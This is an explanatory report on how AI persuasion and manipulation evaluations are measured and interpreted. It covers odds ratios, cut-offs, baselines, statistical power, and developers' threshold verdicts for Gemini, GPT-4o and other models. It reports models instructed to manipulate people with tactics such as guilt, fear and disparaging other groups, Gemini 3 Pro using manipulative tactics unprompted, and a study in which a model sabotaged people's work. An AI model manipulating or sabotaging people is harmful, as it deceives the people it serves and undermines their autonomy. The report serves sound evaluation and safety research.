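Excluding ties greatly changes how often GPT-4 comes out ahead. Suppose one person debates personalised GPT-4 and another, who started from the same rating, debates a human. The pair is a tie if both or neither end above a certain rating, and GPT-4 is ahead if only the person who debated it does. An odds ratio of 1.81 means that GPT-4 is ahead in 64.4% of the pairs that are not ties. If half of those who debated a human ended above the rating, GPT-4 is ahead in 32% of all pairs, the human debater is ahead in 18%, and half are ties. If only a tenth did, GPT-4 is ahead in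 15% of all pairs and 77% are ties.

Others tend to drop the condition when they repeat the figure. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a summary for journalists, describes GPT-4 as more persuasive than humans 64% of the time when it adapts its arguments to personal information. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a 2026 paper on medical chatbots, likewise gives 64.4% without mentioning ties. Both versions suggest that a human was at least as persuasive in only about a third of cases, which the study did not find.

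Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis, which they considered less suitable for ratings of this kind but easier to interpret. In this analysis, personalised GPT-4 did better than the human opponents by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. Part of that difference reflects participants moving away from human opponents, because in every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been arguing for. The movement towards personalised GPT-4 was therefore smaller than 0.36 points.

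The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them (p = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) traced this to a calculation error. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and a p-value of 0.07. Personalisation may still have helped, since only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4 and the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The comparison between personalised GPT-4 and humans stands.

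### Percentage points and scale points

A percentage-point shift is the difference between two shares of people, p₁ − p₀. If 40% of one group and 50% of another would vote for a proposal, the shift is ten percentage points, or ten more people in every hundred.

A scale-point shift is the difference between two average ratings. When the scale runs from 0 to 100, researchers often call this a percentage-point shift as well, although no percentage of people need have done anything. A rise of ten points on such a scale is compatible with very different numbers of people changing sides, if we count a rating above 50 as support:

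- Everyone moves from 20 to 30. Nobody changes sides.
- One person in ten moves from 0 to 100 and the rest stay where they are. Ten in a hundred change sides.
- Everyone moves from 45 to 55. All hundred change sides.

Real opinions are more spread out than this. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, a ten-point rise would move about 16 people in a hundred past 50. Under the same assumptions, the difference in the invented study, with averages of 50 and 55, would move about 8 in a hundred. These are reasonable guesses when nothing better is available, but they depend on the bell curve and on the rating at which someone counts as a supporter.

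In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues list seven experiments in one table and give every effect in "pp", for percentage points, which makes different units easy to confuse. The largest effect is a 40-point rise in the error rate in a study of sabotage, where a model tried to make people get their work wrong. The 12 points for political issues, from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, are a difference in average ratings on a 0–100 scale. Another row gives 17 points for a change in belief about the answers to trivia questions.

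The rows can't be ranked against each other because a person either makes an error or doesn't, while a rating can move by any amount. Ranking them would lead a reader to the unsupported conclusion that AI is more than three times as good at sabotage as at political persuasion. The caption says that the studies measured effects in different ways, but the shared unit makes this warning easy to miss.

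Some percentages describe how much an effect has grown relative to its original size. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model further for persuasion increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and that prompting methods increased it by as much as 27%. If a method raises an effect from 8 points to 12 on a hundred-point scale, the effect has grown by 50% and the average rating has risen by an extra four points. Both "a 50% boost" and "four more points on a hundred-point scale" describe this result accurately, but the first would probably cause more alarm.

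### Standardized effects

A standardized effect expresses a difference in averages as a fraction of how much people vary:

d = (average in the treatment group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

In the invented study, the standardized effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2. Standardizing allows comparisons between experiments that used different scales. For example, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites an average reduction in conspiracy beliefs of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI conversations.

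A standardized effect depends on the standard deviation, which can change for reasons unrelated to persuasion. A five-point shift is an effect of 0.2 when the standard deviation is 25, but it would be 0.5 if researchers recruited people with more similar opinions and the standard deviation were 10. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so a model could move up a category because the participants were more alike.

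A standardized effect also depends on which standard deviation the researchers divide by. Ratings vary a lot between people, but a person's rating before a conversation usually predicts their rating afterwards, so changes in rating vary less. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and the before and after ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes is about 16. The five-point shift is then 0.2 standard deviations of the ratings but 0.32 standard deviations of the changes. Both calculations are legitimate, so a threshold of "0.3 standard deviations" needs to specify the divisor, because this shift would meet it under one calculation but not the other.

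There is a standard formula for converting an odds ratio into a standardized effect:

d = ln(OR) × √3 ÷ π

Dividing the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by π/√3 converts it to a standardized effect, d. For an odds ratio of 3.6, the logarithm is 1.28 and d is about 0.71. The formula assumes that each yes-or-no answer reflects a degree of belief, and that people answer yes if theirs is above some cut-off. It also assumes that degrees of belief in both groups follow logistic distributions of the same width, which are bell curves with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The logarithm of the odds ratio is then the distance between the centres of the two curves, and π/√3 is the standard deviation of each curve in the same units, so d is the distance in standard deviations.

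The formula in effect assumes that persuasion moves everybody by the same amount. If that is false, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose a model converts one unbeliever in ten and has no effect on anyone else. On a topic where 50% of people already believe, it raises the share to 55%, which is an odds ratio of 1.2 and a d of 0.11. On a topic where 1% already believe, it raises the share to 10.9%, which is an odds ratio of 12 and a d of about 1.4. The formula would make the model look weak in the first case and extremely strong in the second, although the model converted the same fraction of unbelievers in both.

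The conversion is therefore least reliable for harms that affect few people, such as fraud. The underlying scale is also hard to identify when the outcome is an action, such as transferring money.

### Where the cut-off falls

Turning a rating into a yes or a no requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can matter as much as the size of the effect. For example, *Eight weeks* reports one result in three ways. A single, open attempt at persuasion in a survey chat moved opinions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, by 0.36 standard deviations. That equalled 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and 21 percentage points when the researchers treated one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote.

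(The 0.36 has nothing to do with the 0.36 in the GPT-4 debates. There it was a number of points on a five-point scale, and the equivalent figure here is 0.49.)

A simple model predicts a much smaller change in votes than the 21-point shift. If opinions follow a normal curve and the cut-off is in the middle, raising opinions by 0.36 standard deviations increases the share above the cut-off from 50% to 64%, or 14 points. Moving the cut-off elsewhere adds at most a fraction of a point. The interval for the 21-point shift, 16.9 to 24.9, lies well above 14, so chance is not a good explanation for the gap.

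How the researchers constructed the vote probably explains much of the gap. They counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes, and neutral or opposed answers as a no. The chatbot argued against each participant's existing view, so a supporter who moved one step, from mild support to neutral, changed from a yes to a no. On a five-point scale, many people can be one step from the cut-off, and a normal curve does not describe their answers well. Supporters also moved further than opponents (0.42 standard deviations versus 0.22). The 0.36 is for an average of three questions, and answers to the question about the monthly payment may have moved more than answers to the other two.

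If the researchers had grouped neutral answers with support, supporters would have counted as shifting only if they became opponents, and the shift could have been quite different. They chose the coding after the experiment to put the result in perspective, and labelled it that way. Using it as a basis for a threshold would need more justification, because neutral people in a real referendum may stay at home or split between the two sides.

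The cut-off matters even more when the outcome is extreme. If only 2% of people would cross it without the model, the same shift of 0.36 standard deviations raises that share to 4.5%, again assuming a normal curve. That is an increase of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 14 when the cut-off was in the middle, but it more than doubles the number of people who cross. If crossing means sending one's savings to a stranger, the smaller increase could easily be the more serious one.

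### Success rates that count any movement

Shanghai AI Lab's published success rate for persuasion counts any movement in the intended direction, which is about the lowest cut-off possible. In the 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, talked with a model that argued for the opposite side, and rated their agreement again. The aim was to move people across the middle of the scale, but someone who goes from 2 to 3, and still firmly disagrees, counts the same as someone who goes from 2 to 9.

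The human experiment included 8,913 people, ten models and nine topics, including nuclear energy and a ban on disposable plastic. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest success rate, at 63.1%. In 22.3% of its conversations the person's view didn't change, and in 14.6% the person moved the other way. Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest success rate, at 41.1%, with 27.8% moving the other way.

The lab describes no control group, so we can't subtract the changes in rating that would have happened anyway. Even a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic would have had a success rate well above zero. The measure also biases these background changes towards success. If someone starts at 1 and the model argues for the statement, their rating can only go up, so any change counts as persuasion, even if it comes from a careless answer. The same is true of someone who starts at 10 when the model argues against the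 statement, since their rating can only go down.

The lab also published an average shift for each model, which should be more informative than a success rate, but the averages don't fit the other results. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the average shift was 1.83 points, with a standard deviation of 1.42. If that average covered everyone, the 41.1% who moved in the intended direction must have moved by at least 4.5 points on average, because everyone else either didn't move or moved the other way. The standard deviation would then have to be at least 2.2, not 1.42. The average most likely covers only the people who moved as intended. If so, and if ratings moved in whole points, the average over all of Qwen's conversations was at most about half a point.

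Shanghai AI Lab set its yellow line, the early-warning level, at a 60% success rate. Only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it in tests with human participants. The lab still placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion. The evidence for this comes largely from tests without human participants, in which a model tried to persuade OpenAI's o4-mini, which played a voter.

There were two such tests in 2025. One repeated the human experiment with o4-mini in place of the participants, and success rates ranged from 49.1% to 93.7%. The other used a yes-or-no vote on ballot proposals, and success rates ranged from 56.8% to 97.2%.

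The lab noted that the models were easier to persuade than people, but it still saw some promise in using them as stand-ins because the overall trend looked similar. The individual results give less reason for confidence. GPT-4o ranked ninth out of ten with human participants, at 43.5%, but second with o4-mini as the simulated voter, at 89.5%. A safety team that relied on the simulation would have overestimated how persuasive GPT-4o was relative to the other models.

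The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests ten newer models only on other models. Success rates were about 82% to 99% for reversing an attitude and 65.3% to 94.4% in the vote. The lab concluded that recent reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier ones. This may also hold for people, but the new figures measure how readily a language model changes its answer, and nobody can convert them into a percentage-point shift among humans.

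### What a report needs to include

For a yes-or-no outcome, a reader needs the number of people in each group and how many of them showed the outcome. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people in the comparison group support a proposal, and 400 out of 1,000 do after talking with a model. From these counts, a reader can calculate that support rose by 10 percentage points (95% interval 5.8 to 14.2), that a third more people support the proposal, and that the odds ratio is 1.56. A reader given only one of these results can't work out the counts or the other results. For example, a shift of 21 points is an odds ratio of about 2.4 if support in the comparison group is 50%, and about 4.0 if it is 10%.

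For ratings, a report should give at least the average and standard deviation in each group, the ends of the scale and, if it includes a standardized effect, the standard deviation used to calculate it. Readers can then convert between scale points and standardized effects, but they can't tell how many people changed sides. For that, the report also has to state a cut-off, preferably one the researchers chose before seeing the data, and the share of each group above it. The share of people who gave each answer would be better still, because readers could then apply a cut-off that fits the harm they are worried about. If the researchers adjusted an odds ratio for starting views, they should give the unadjusted shares too.

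When an odds ratio is converted to percentage points, its interval needs converting too. In the GPT-4 debates, the odds ratio of 1.81 corresponds to a shift of 14 points for participants who would otherwise have had an even chance of ending above a given rating. The ends of its interval, 1.26 and 2.61, correspond to shifts of about 6 and 22 points. If a developer had set a threshold at ten points, the estimate would be above it, but the data would also be compatible with an effect well below it.

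## How Google DeepMind goes from an odds ratio to a verdict

Google DeepMind has published more about its manipulation tests than the other developers that set a threshold for manipulation. The main documents are its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and a larger study of the same model, with 10,101 participants in nine experiments, which Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026. They show the company's reasoning from a participant's rating to an odds ratio, and most of its reasoning from there to the verdict that the model has not reached the threshold.

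### What participants do

Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their position on a topic from 0 to 100, then either chatted about it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read six information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. The researchers then asked participants to rate their position again and to make two commitments, one in principle and one that cost money.

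The policy experiments covered issues such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. Participants could commit by signing a petition and by donating some or all of a promised bonus (£3 in the UK) to a non-profit. In finance, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then accept an offer to talk to a financial adviser and stake another £1 bonus on the split they had chosen. In health, participants chose between a more effective supplement and one with a lower risk of side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of a few days.

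The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious. In some conversations the model argued for the steadier fund, and moving someone towards it counted as success just as moving them towards the riskier one did. The experiments therefore test whether a model can move people in a direction someone else has chosen. Akbulut and colleagues treat the small stakes as an indicator of larger risks, arguing that minor harms to individuals may add up across a society.

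For one of the two groups that talked with the model, the model had instructions to manipulate (*explicit steering*), which represents an operator who sets out to manipulate people. For the other group, it had only a hidden goal (*non-explicit steering*). This represents an operator whose instructions look innocent because they only state an aim, such as promoting a fund.

### Turning ratings into odds ratios

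An odds ratio needs a yes-or-no outcome, and a rating from 0 to 100 isn't one. Akbulut and colleagues convert it by splitting the scale at 50 and defining success according to where each person started:

- For someone who started on the opposite side from the model's goal, success is a *flip*, which means crossing 50.
- For someone who started on the same side, or at exactly 50, success is a *strengthening*, which means moving further towards the goal.

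Each person counts towards only one of these measures. The odds ratio compares people who talked with the model to people who read the cards. Suppose 200 people in each group started out opposed, and 100 flipped after talking with the model but only 60 after reading the cards. The odds of flipping are 100/100 and 60/140, so the odds ratio is 2.3.

This discards most of the information in the ratings. A move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, as does a move from 5 to 95, but a move from 5 to 45 does not. The definition of strengthening sets no minimum distance, so a move from 60 to 61 appears to count. The comparison with the cards corrects for careless answers, but two models could still have the same odds ratio even if one moved undecided people just past the midpoint and the other turned firm opponents into firm supporters.

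The petition measure has a different problem, which is that it can show an effect even when the model has made nobody more willing to act on their views. The researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final view, and counted a signature only if the petition also matched the model's goal. Suppose 40% of people will sign any petition they agree with. If 50 people in 100 end up on the goal's side after reading the cards, 20 sign a petition that counts. If 65 do after talking with the model, 26 sign, and the odds ratio is 1.4.

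### Results by domain and outcome

The table shows which differences were statistically significant after Akbulut and colleagues corrected for running several tests. "Both" means the model did better than the cards under both kinds of steering.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Both | Both; explicit steering also did better than non-explicit | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards |
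| Flipped belief | Both | Both | Explicit steering did better than the cards and non-explicit steering |
| Commitment in principle | Both (petition) | No significant difference (financial adviser) | No significant difference (health adviser) |
| Commitment of money | No significant difference (donation) | Both (investing the bonus) | No significant difference (supplement trial) |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. It changed beliefs more reliably than actions. In health, it changed some people's preferences between supplements but had no detectable effect on whether they would pay for one.

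The cards used for comparison may explain part of the gap between domains. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may result from its safety training on medical topics. They also suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with technical details in finance better than cards could. If so, some of the model's largest effects came from teaching people about funds, which few would call manipulation.

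Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result in one domain does not predict the result in another. Results also differed between countries, mainly between India and the other two.

### More manipulation, no more success

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's messages under explicit steering contained at least one of the eight manipulative tactics that Akbulut and colleagues looked for, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the policy outcomes, including how many people changed their minds, signed or donated.

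The researchers also checked whether particular tactics correlated with success. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed. Those in which it disparaged other groups, or made people doubt their surroundings, were more likely to end in a change of belief. These correlations are not corrected for the number of tests, and they may be weak evidence of what the tactics do. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting, and that resistance would also explain the failure.

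Akbulut and colleagues infer that evaluators have to measure propensity and efficacy separately. These results give little support for using an automated count of manipulative messages in place of an experiment with thousands of people, though the count would be cheaper and more convenient.

### The verdicts on Gemini

The Gemini 3 Pro assessment used a smaller version of this experiment, with 610 people in the UK. Google DeepMind instructed the model to persuade participants of a position and gave it manipulative tactics, which it did not have to use. The behavioural outcomes were signing a petition or donating, as in the policy experiments. The assessment reported no outcomes for finance, where Akbulut and colleagues later found the model most effective.

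Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both did significantly better than the cards on most measures. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between the two models and said the results "did not near alert thresholds". It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the Critical Capability Level for manipulation.

The company based this verdict mainly on efficacy, because the level concerns what a misused model could achieve. In the company's propensity tests, Gemini 3 Pro had used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not its instructions encouraged them. Google DeepMind wrote that it saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, and that it would keep monitoring the behaviour. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.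 Their test measured how often the model complies with bad requests rather than how well it persuades.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer before answering. The largest odds ratio for belief change, compared with the cards, was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. The company again placed the model below the alert threshold.

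Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fourteen pages to harmful manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It has separate parts on threat models, elicitation (how testers try to bring out a model's full ability) and independent testing.

### The alert threshold has no published number

Google DeepMind did not give a number for the manipulation alert threshold in its assessment of either Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the threshold is an odds ratio, it must be above 3.6, because both models reached that figure and stayed below the threshold, but it could be 4 or 40. The threshold might also combine several measures or depend partly on judgement.

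The cyberattack results for Gemini 3 Pro are easier to follow. Google DeepMind reported that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. The model then completed none of 13 harder, more realistic challenges from start to finish, so the company judged it below the critical level. Readers can see this reasoning and dispute it, but for manipulation they have to take the company's word that 3.6 is low enough.

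Google DeepMind has a case for its approach. It says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it describes both the level and its assessment as exploratory. A number chosen now might well be wrong, and it could be hard to abandon once published. The company also doesn't rely on its tests alone in every domain. For weapons, it describes the verdict as a holistic decision led by experts. It says it applies a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and threat models. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards, as it did for a time with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the weapons domain.

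Google DeepMind also relies on the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level, which it calls a safety buffer. This is sensible, and it means the alert threshold does not have to mark the exact point where harm begins. But the buffer has to be wide enough to cover both the progress models make between tests and the error in the tests, and nobody outside the company can check its width without knowing where the two levels are.

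The sampling error in the odds ratio is probably large, because each belief measure covers only some of the participants. People who start out opposed count towards one measure and everyone else towards the other. Suppose 105 people talked with the model and 95 read the cards, about half of each group in the Gemini 3 Pro study. If 30% of the card readers changed their minds and the odds ratio was 3.6, the 95% interval would run from about 2.0 to 6.5. An alert threshold of 10 would be well above that interval, but a threshold of 5 would fall inside it, so the true odds ratio could be above 5 even though the estimate is below it.

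The matching figures for the two models are also weaker evidence than they look. If they came from two separate studies of this size, the newer model's true odds ratio could be less than half the older one's or more than twice as high. Each figure is the largest of several noisy results, and such maximums tend to be overestimates. The two figures may also come from different measures.

### What a study of 610 people can miss

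Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro showed "no significant uplift versus prior models". How reassuring this is depends on the study's minimum detectable effect, which is conventionally the smallest true effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

The company gave no such figure for this comparison, so the following calculation is not its own. Of the 610 participants, 189 read the cards and 421 talked with a model. The number who talked with each model isn't stated, but an even split between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro would put about 210 people in each group. Suppose also that the older model succeeded with 60% of them. A test at the usual 5% level finds a difference four times in five if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. (That is 1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of finding it.) If the newer model succeeded with 73%, then:

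standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40/210 + 0.73 × 0.27/210) ≈ 0.046

2.8 × 0.046 ≈ 0.13

So the study could reliably detect an improvement of about 13 percentage points, from 60% to 73%, which is an odds ratio of 1.8 between the two models. It would often miss anything smaller:

| True odds ratio between the models | Success rate of the newer model | Chance that the study misses the difference |
|---|---|---|
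| 1.25 | 65% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 49% |
| 1.8 | 73% | 19% |
| 2.0 | 75% | 9% |

The minimum detectable odds ratio depends little on the assumed success rate, staying between about 1.7 and 1.9 for any rate from 20% to 60%. Group size matters more. If only half the participants started out opposed to the model's goal, the measure of flipped belief would cover about 105 people per model, and the minimum detectable odds ratio would rise to about 2.3. It would be higher still if the company corrected for testing several outcomes, or if several development versions of Gemini 3 Pro shared the same 421 people.

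So the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two models are equally persuasive. If both models had succeeded with 60% of their participants, the 95% interval for the odds ratio between them would still run from 0.68 to 1.48. That range is consistent with equal models, but also with a newer model that has nearly one and a half times the odds of success, or one that has become worse.

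The March 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,100 people under each condition in each domain, with the three countries combined. By the same arithmetic, a study of that size can detect a difference of about six points in commitments, where every participant counts, at the same success rate. Its finding that more manipulation brought no more success in the policy experiments therefore rules out a much wider range of effects than Google DeepMind's finding about successive models does.

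### Small gains across generations

Suppose each new model raises the odds of success by a quarter, an odds ratio of 1.25, and the company compares each one only with the model before it, in groups of 210. After four generations, the success rate has risen from 60% to 79%, and the odds are 2.4 times what they were. Yet there is about a 45% chance that none of the four comparisons is statistically significant, in which case the company could truthfully report each time that the new model showed no significant gain over the last.

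If it instead compared the fourth new model directly with the original, in groups of the same size, it would find the difference about 99% of the time. Keeping an old model as a fixed point of comparison therefore protects against this kind of drift with little extra effort.

Google DeepMind already has a fixed baseline in the cards. If the cards, topics and kinds of participant stay the same, the odds ratio against the cards will rise as models improve, whatever the comparison with the previous model shows. In this example, it would rise from 3.6 to 8.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds ratio against the cards is therefore more useful than a statement that the model did not differ from Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing with the cards also fits the threshold's own baseline, a world without generative AI. But this safeguard works only if the company reports the odds ratio for each model and keeps the alert threshold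 fixed.

Four generations can pass quickly. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has entries for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from September and October 2026. Some releases also draw on tests of other models. Google DeepMind (2026) refers to frontier safety evaluations of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash in its August 2026 card for the Gemini 3.5 Audio models. Akbulut and colleagues tested persuasion only in text and left audio to future research, so we can't tell from their results whether a model becomes more persuasive when it speaks.

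### Rules that require evidence of safety

An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption that there is no difference. The researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are prepared to ignore. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, and conclude that the models are equivalent only if the data make this unlikely. Only an increase in persuasiveness matters for safety, so the test requires only that the upper end of the interval be below the margin.

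With a margin of 1.25, a study of 210 people per model would probably fail even if the models were equally persuasive. If both succeeded with exactly 60% of people, the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would be about 1.39, which is above the margin. To have an 80% chance of passing when the models are equal, the study would need roughly 1,030 people per model, or about 310 with a margin of 1.5.

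The company can recruit samples of that size, since the March 2026 study had about 1,100 people per condition in each domain. Choosing the margin is harder, because a 25% increase in the odds may be trivial for a model far below the critical level but matters a great deal for one just below it.

The same rule can be used instead of comparing the measured odds ratio itself with the alert threshold. In the example above, the interval around 3.6 ran from 2.0 to 6.5. If the alert threshold were 5, the model would pass if judged by the measured odds ratio but fail if judged by the upper bound. With four times as many participants and the same measured odds ratio, the interval would run from about 2.7 to 4.8, and the model would pass either way.

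A rule on the upper bound gives developers a reason to run larger studies, because a small study makes a model harder to clear. Treating "no significant difference" as reassurance does the opposite, since a developer that recruits fewer people is more likely to get that result. Under the upper-bound rule, noise would cause some harmless models to trigger the alert. That is tolerable at an alert threshold, where the consequence is a closer look, but it would be harder to justify at the critical level, where the consequence is added safeguards.

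A rule of this kind also follows from Google DeepMind's own standard. The company says it will add safeguards if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level. At least for the people and topics in the experiment, an upper bound below the threshold would be much stronger evidence against that than a non-significant result, which rules out very little.

Google DeepMind could also detect smaller effects with the same number of participants. An odds ratio of 1.8 corresponds to a shift of roughly eight points on the 0–100 scale, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points and the standard conversion. A study with 210 people per model could detect a difference of about seven points by comparing average final ratings directly. Adjusting for people's first ratings would reduce this to about four points if the first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.8. Google DeepMind already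 collects both ratings in all of these experiments.

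## Choosing what the model is compared with

Google DeepMind's odds ratio of 3.6 depends on the information cards as well as on Gemini, since less persuasive cards would have produced a higher figure. Every persuasion score depends on what the model is compared with. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, but by 7 points compared with a video of a human advocate.

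Both figures are correct, and the threshold's wording determines which is relevant. The table lists the usual comparisons. In the last comparison, the other model is the one being persuaded.

| Compared with | Question it answers | Closest threshold wording |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasive message | How far does the model move people at all? | Google's "substantially change beliefs and behavior" |
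| One-sided text or video | What does the model add to ordinary campaign material? | OpenAI's medium level of 2023, which mentions newspaper opinion pieces |
| An earlier model | Has persuasiveness risen since the last release? | None, though it can help show when a model is nearing an alert threshold |
| Ordinary people | Could the model replace an untrained caller? | OpenAI's medium level, which also mentions a conversation with a random person |
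| Expert persuaders | Could the model replace a professional? | OpenAI's high level, loosely; the European Code where it concerns powerful decision-makers |
| Another model, as the target | Can the model get a chatbot to do something? | None |

### No message and one-sided material

In the immigration experiment, the researchers asked people whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. They counted any support as a yes, so the results are shares of people who expressed support. Compared with the unrelated video, the four AI models together raised support by 20.3 points, and a human advocate in a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The models' advantage over the advocate was therefore 6.8 points.

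The more persuasive the one-sided material is, the smaller the model's added effect looks. If the video had been as persuasive as the models, the added effect would have been zero, even though each would have changed the minds of 20 people in 100. A report that a model "did no better than a leaflet" could therefore mean that the model was weak or that the leaflet was very persuasive.

Odds ratios shrink in the same way. Suppose 40% of the people who watched the unrelated video supported the policy. The models' odds ratio would then be 2.3 compared with that video and 1.3 compared with the advocate. If a developer had set an alert threshold at 2, the models would cross it in the first comparison but not in the second.

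The baseline also changes the ratio between two models' effects. Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8, so Claude's effect was 19% larger. Relative to the human advocate, their effects were 8.9 and 5.3 points, so Claude's was 68% larger. The gap is 3.6 points in both cases, which is a good reason to compare models by differences rather than ratios.

The advocate had a minute at most, whereas the typical conversation lasted seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot. Some of the seven points may come from the extra time, so this is a poor test of whether the chatbot argues better than the advocate. It is still a fair test of whether a chatbot outperforms the advertisements that campaigns actually use.

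For a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from an earlier study, in which a human advertisement had moved opinion by 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced this to 5.9 points. The AI models moved opinion by 13.6 points, so their lead is 3.9 points without the adjustment and 7.7 with it.

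Who wrote the baseline text also matters. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a large experiment in which a single static message written by a model shifted policy attitudes by about 6 points compared with a control group. If evaluators use such a message as the baseline, they subtract some of the model's own persuasive ability from its score. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, so a text baseline for its threshold should be written by a human.

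Whether to compare the model with persuasive text or with no message should depend on what the target would otherwise have encountered. A voter in a close election will see plenty of one-sided material anyway, so text is the better baseline. Someone a fraudster contacts unexpectedly would probably have received nothing, so comparing the fraudster's chatbot with a persuasive leaflet would understate the damage. An experiment can include both baselines by adding one more group.

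### An earlier model

A comparison with an earlier model shows whether persuasiveness has increased, but not how persuasive the earlier model already was. It suits decisions about whether to release an update. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, concludes that the new model, with its safeguards, poses no significantly greater risk than previous generations, which is reassuring only if those generations were safe.

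Some comparisons between models measure which message people judge more persuasive, not whether it persuades them. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (2025) describes a test in which people read two short political messages from different models and chose the more persuasive one. o1 won 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o. This suggests that o1 wrote slightly better messages, but the messages from both models may not have changed anyone's mind.

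### Ordinary people

OpenAI's 2023 scale compared models with people, as did its early tests. In one test, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race either listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation. The voice was either GPT-4o's or a human's. OpenAI then measured changes in which party people said they would prefer in a hypothetical choice.

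GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. OpenAI rated the voice mode as low risk. Comparing the model with humans in the same format was a good choice, because the format could not explain the difference. But these percentages do not measure how large either effect was.

For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated text as just over the threshold for medium risk. If the AI and the writers were equally persuasive, each would lead in about six comparisons. Three is therefore a weak result if OpenAI counted any lead, and a stronger one if it counted only statistically significant leads. It is unclear from the GPT-4o system card which it counted.

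By early 2025, OpenAI was also ranking its models against users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Human evaluators read a post with a reply from either a human or a model and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The model's percentile was the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI said it would consider a score well above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

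The evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed and did not report whether it had changed their own minds. A percentile also ranks the model without measuring the size of its effect. If a typical reply changes the mind of one reader in 100 and an excellent one changes three, a model at the 90th percentile changes at most three.

OpenAI rated o3-mini as medium risk for persuasion because it "does not outperform top human writers". But the framework defined high risk by comparison with a country-wide change agent, and a model could outscore every reply on a forum without matching such an agent. The test could therefore help show that a model was below the high level, but could hardly show that a model had reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* also gives a medium rating for persuasion.

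Forum users and survey participants may not try very hard to persuade. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying human persuaders for success. Other participants took a two-choice quiz and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

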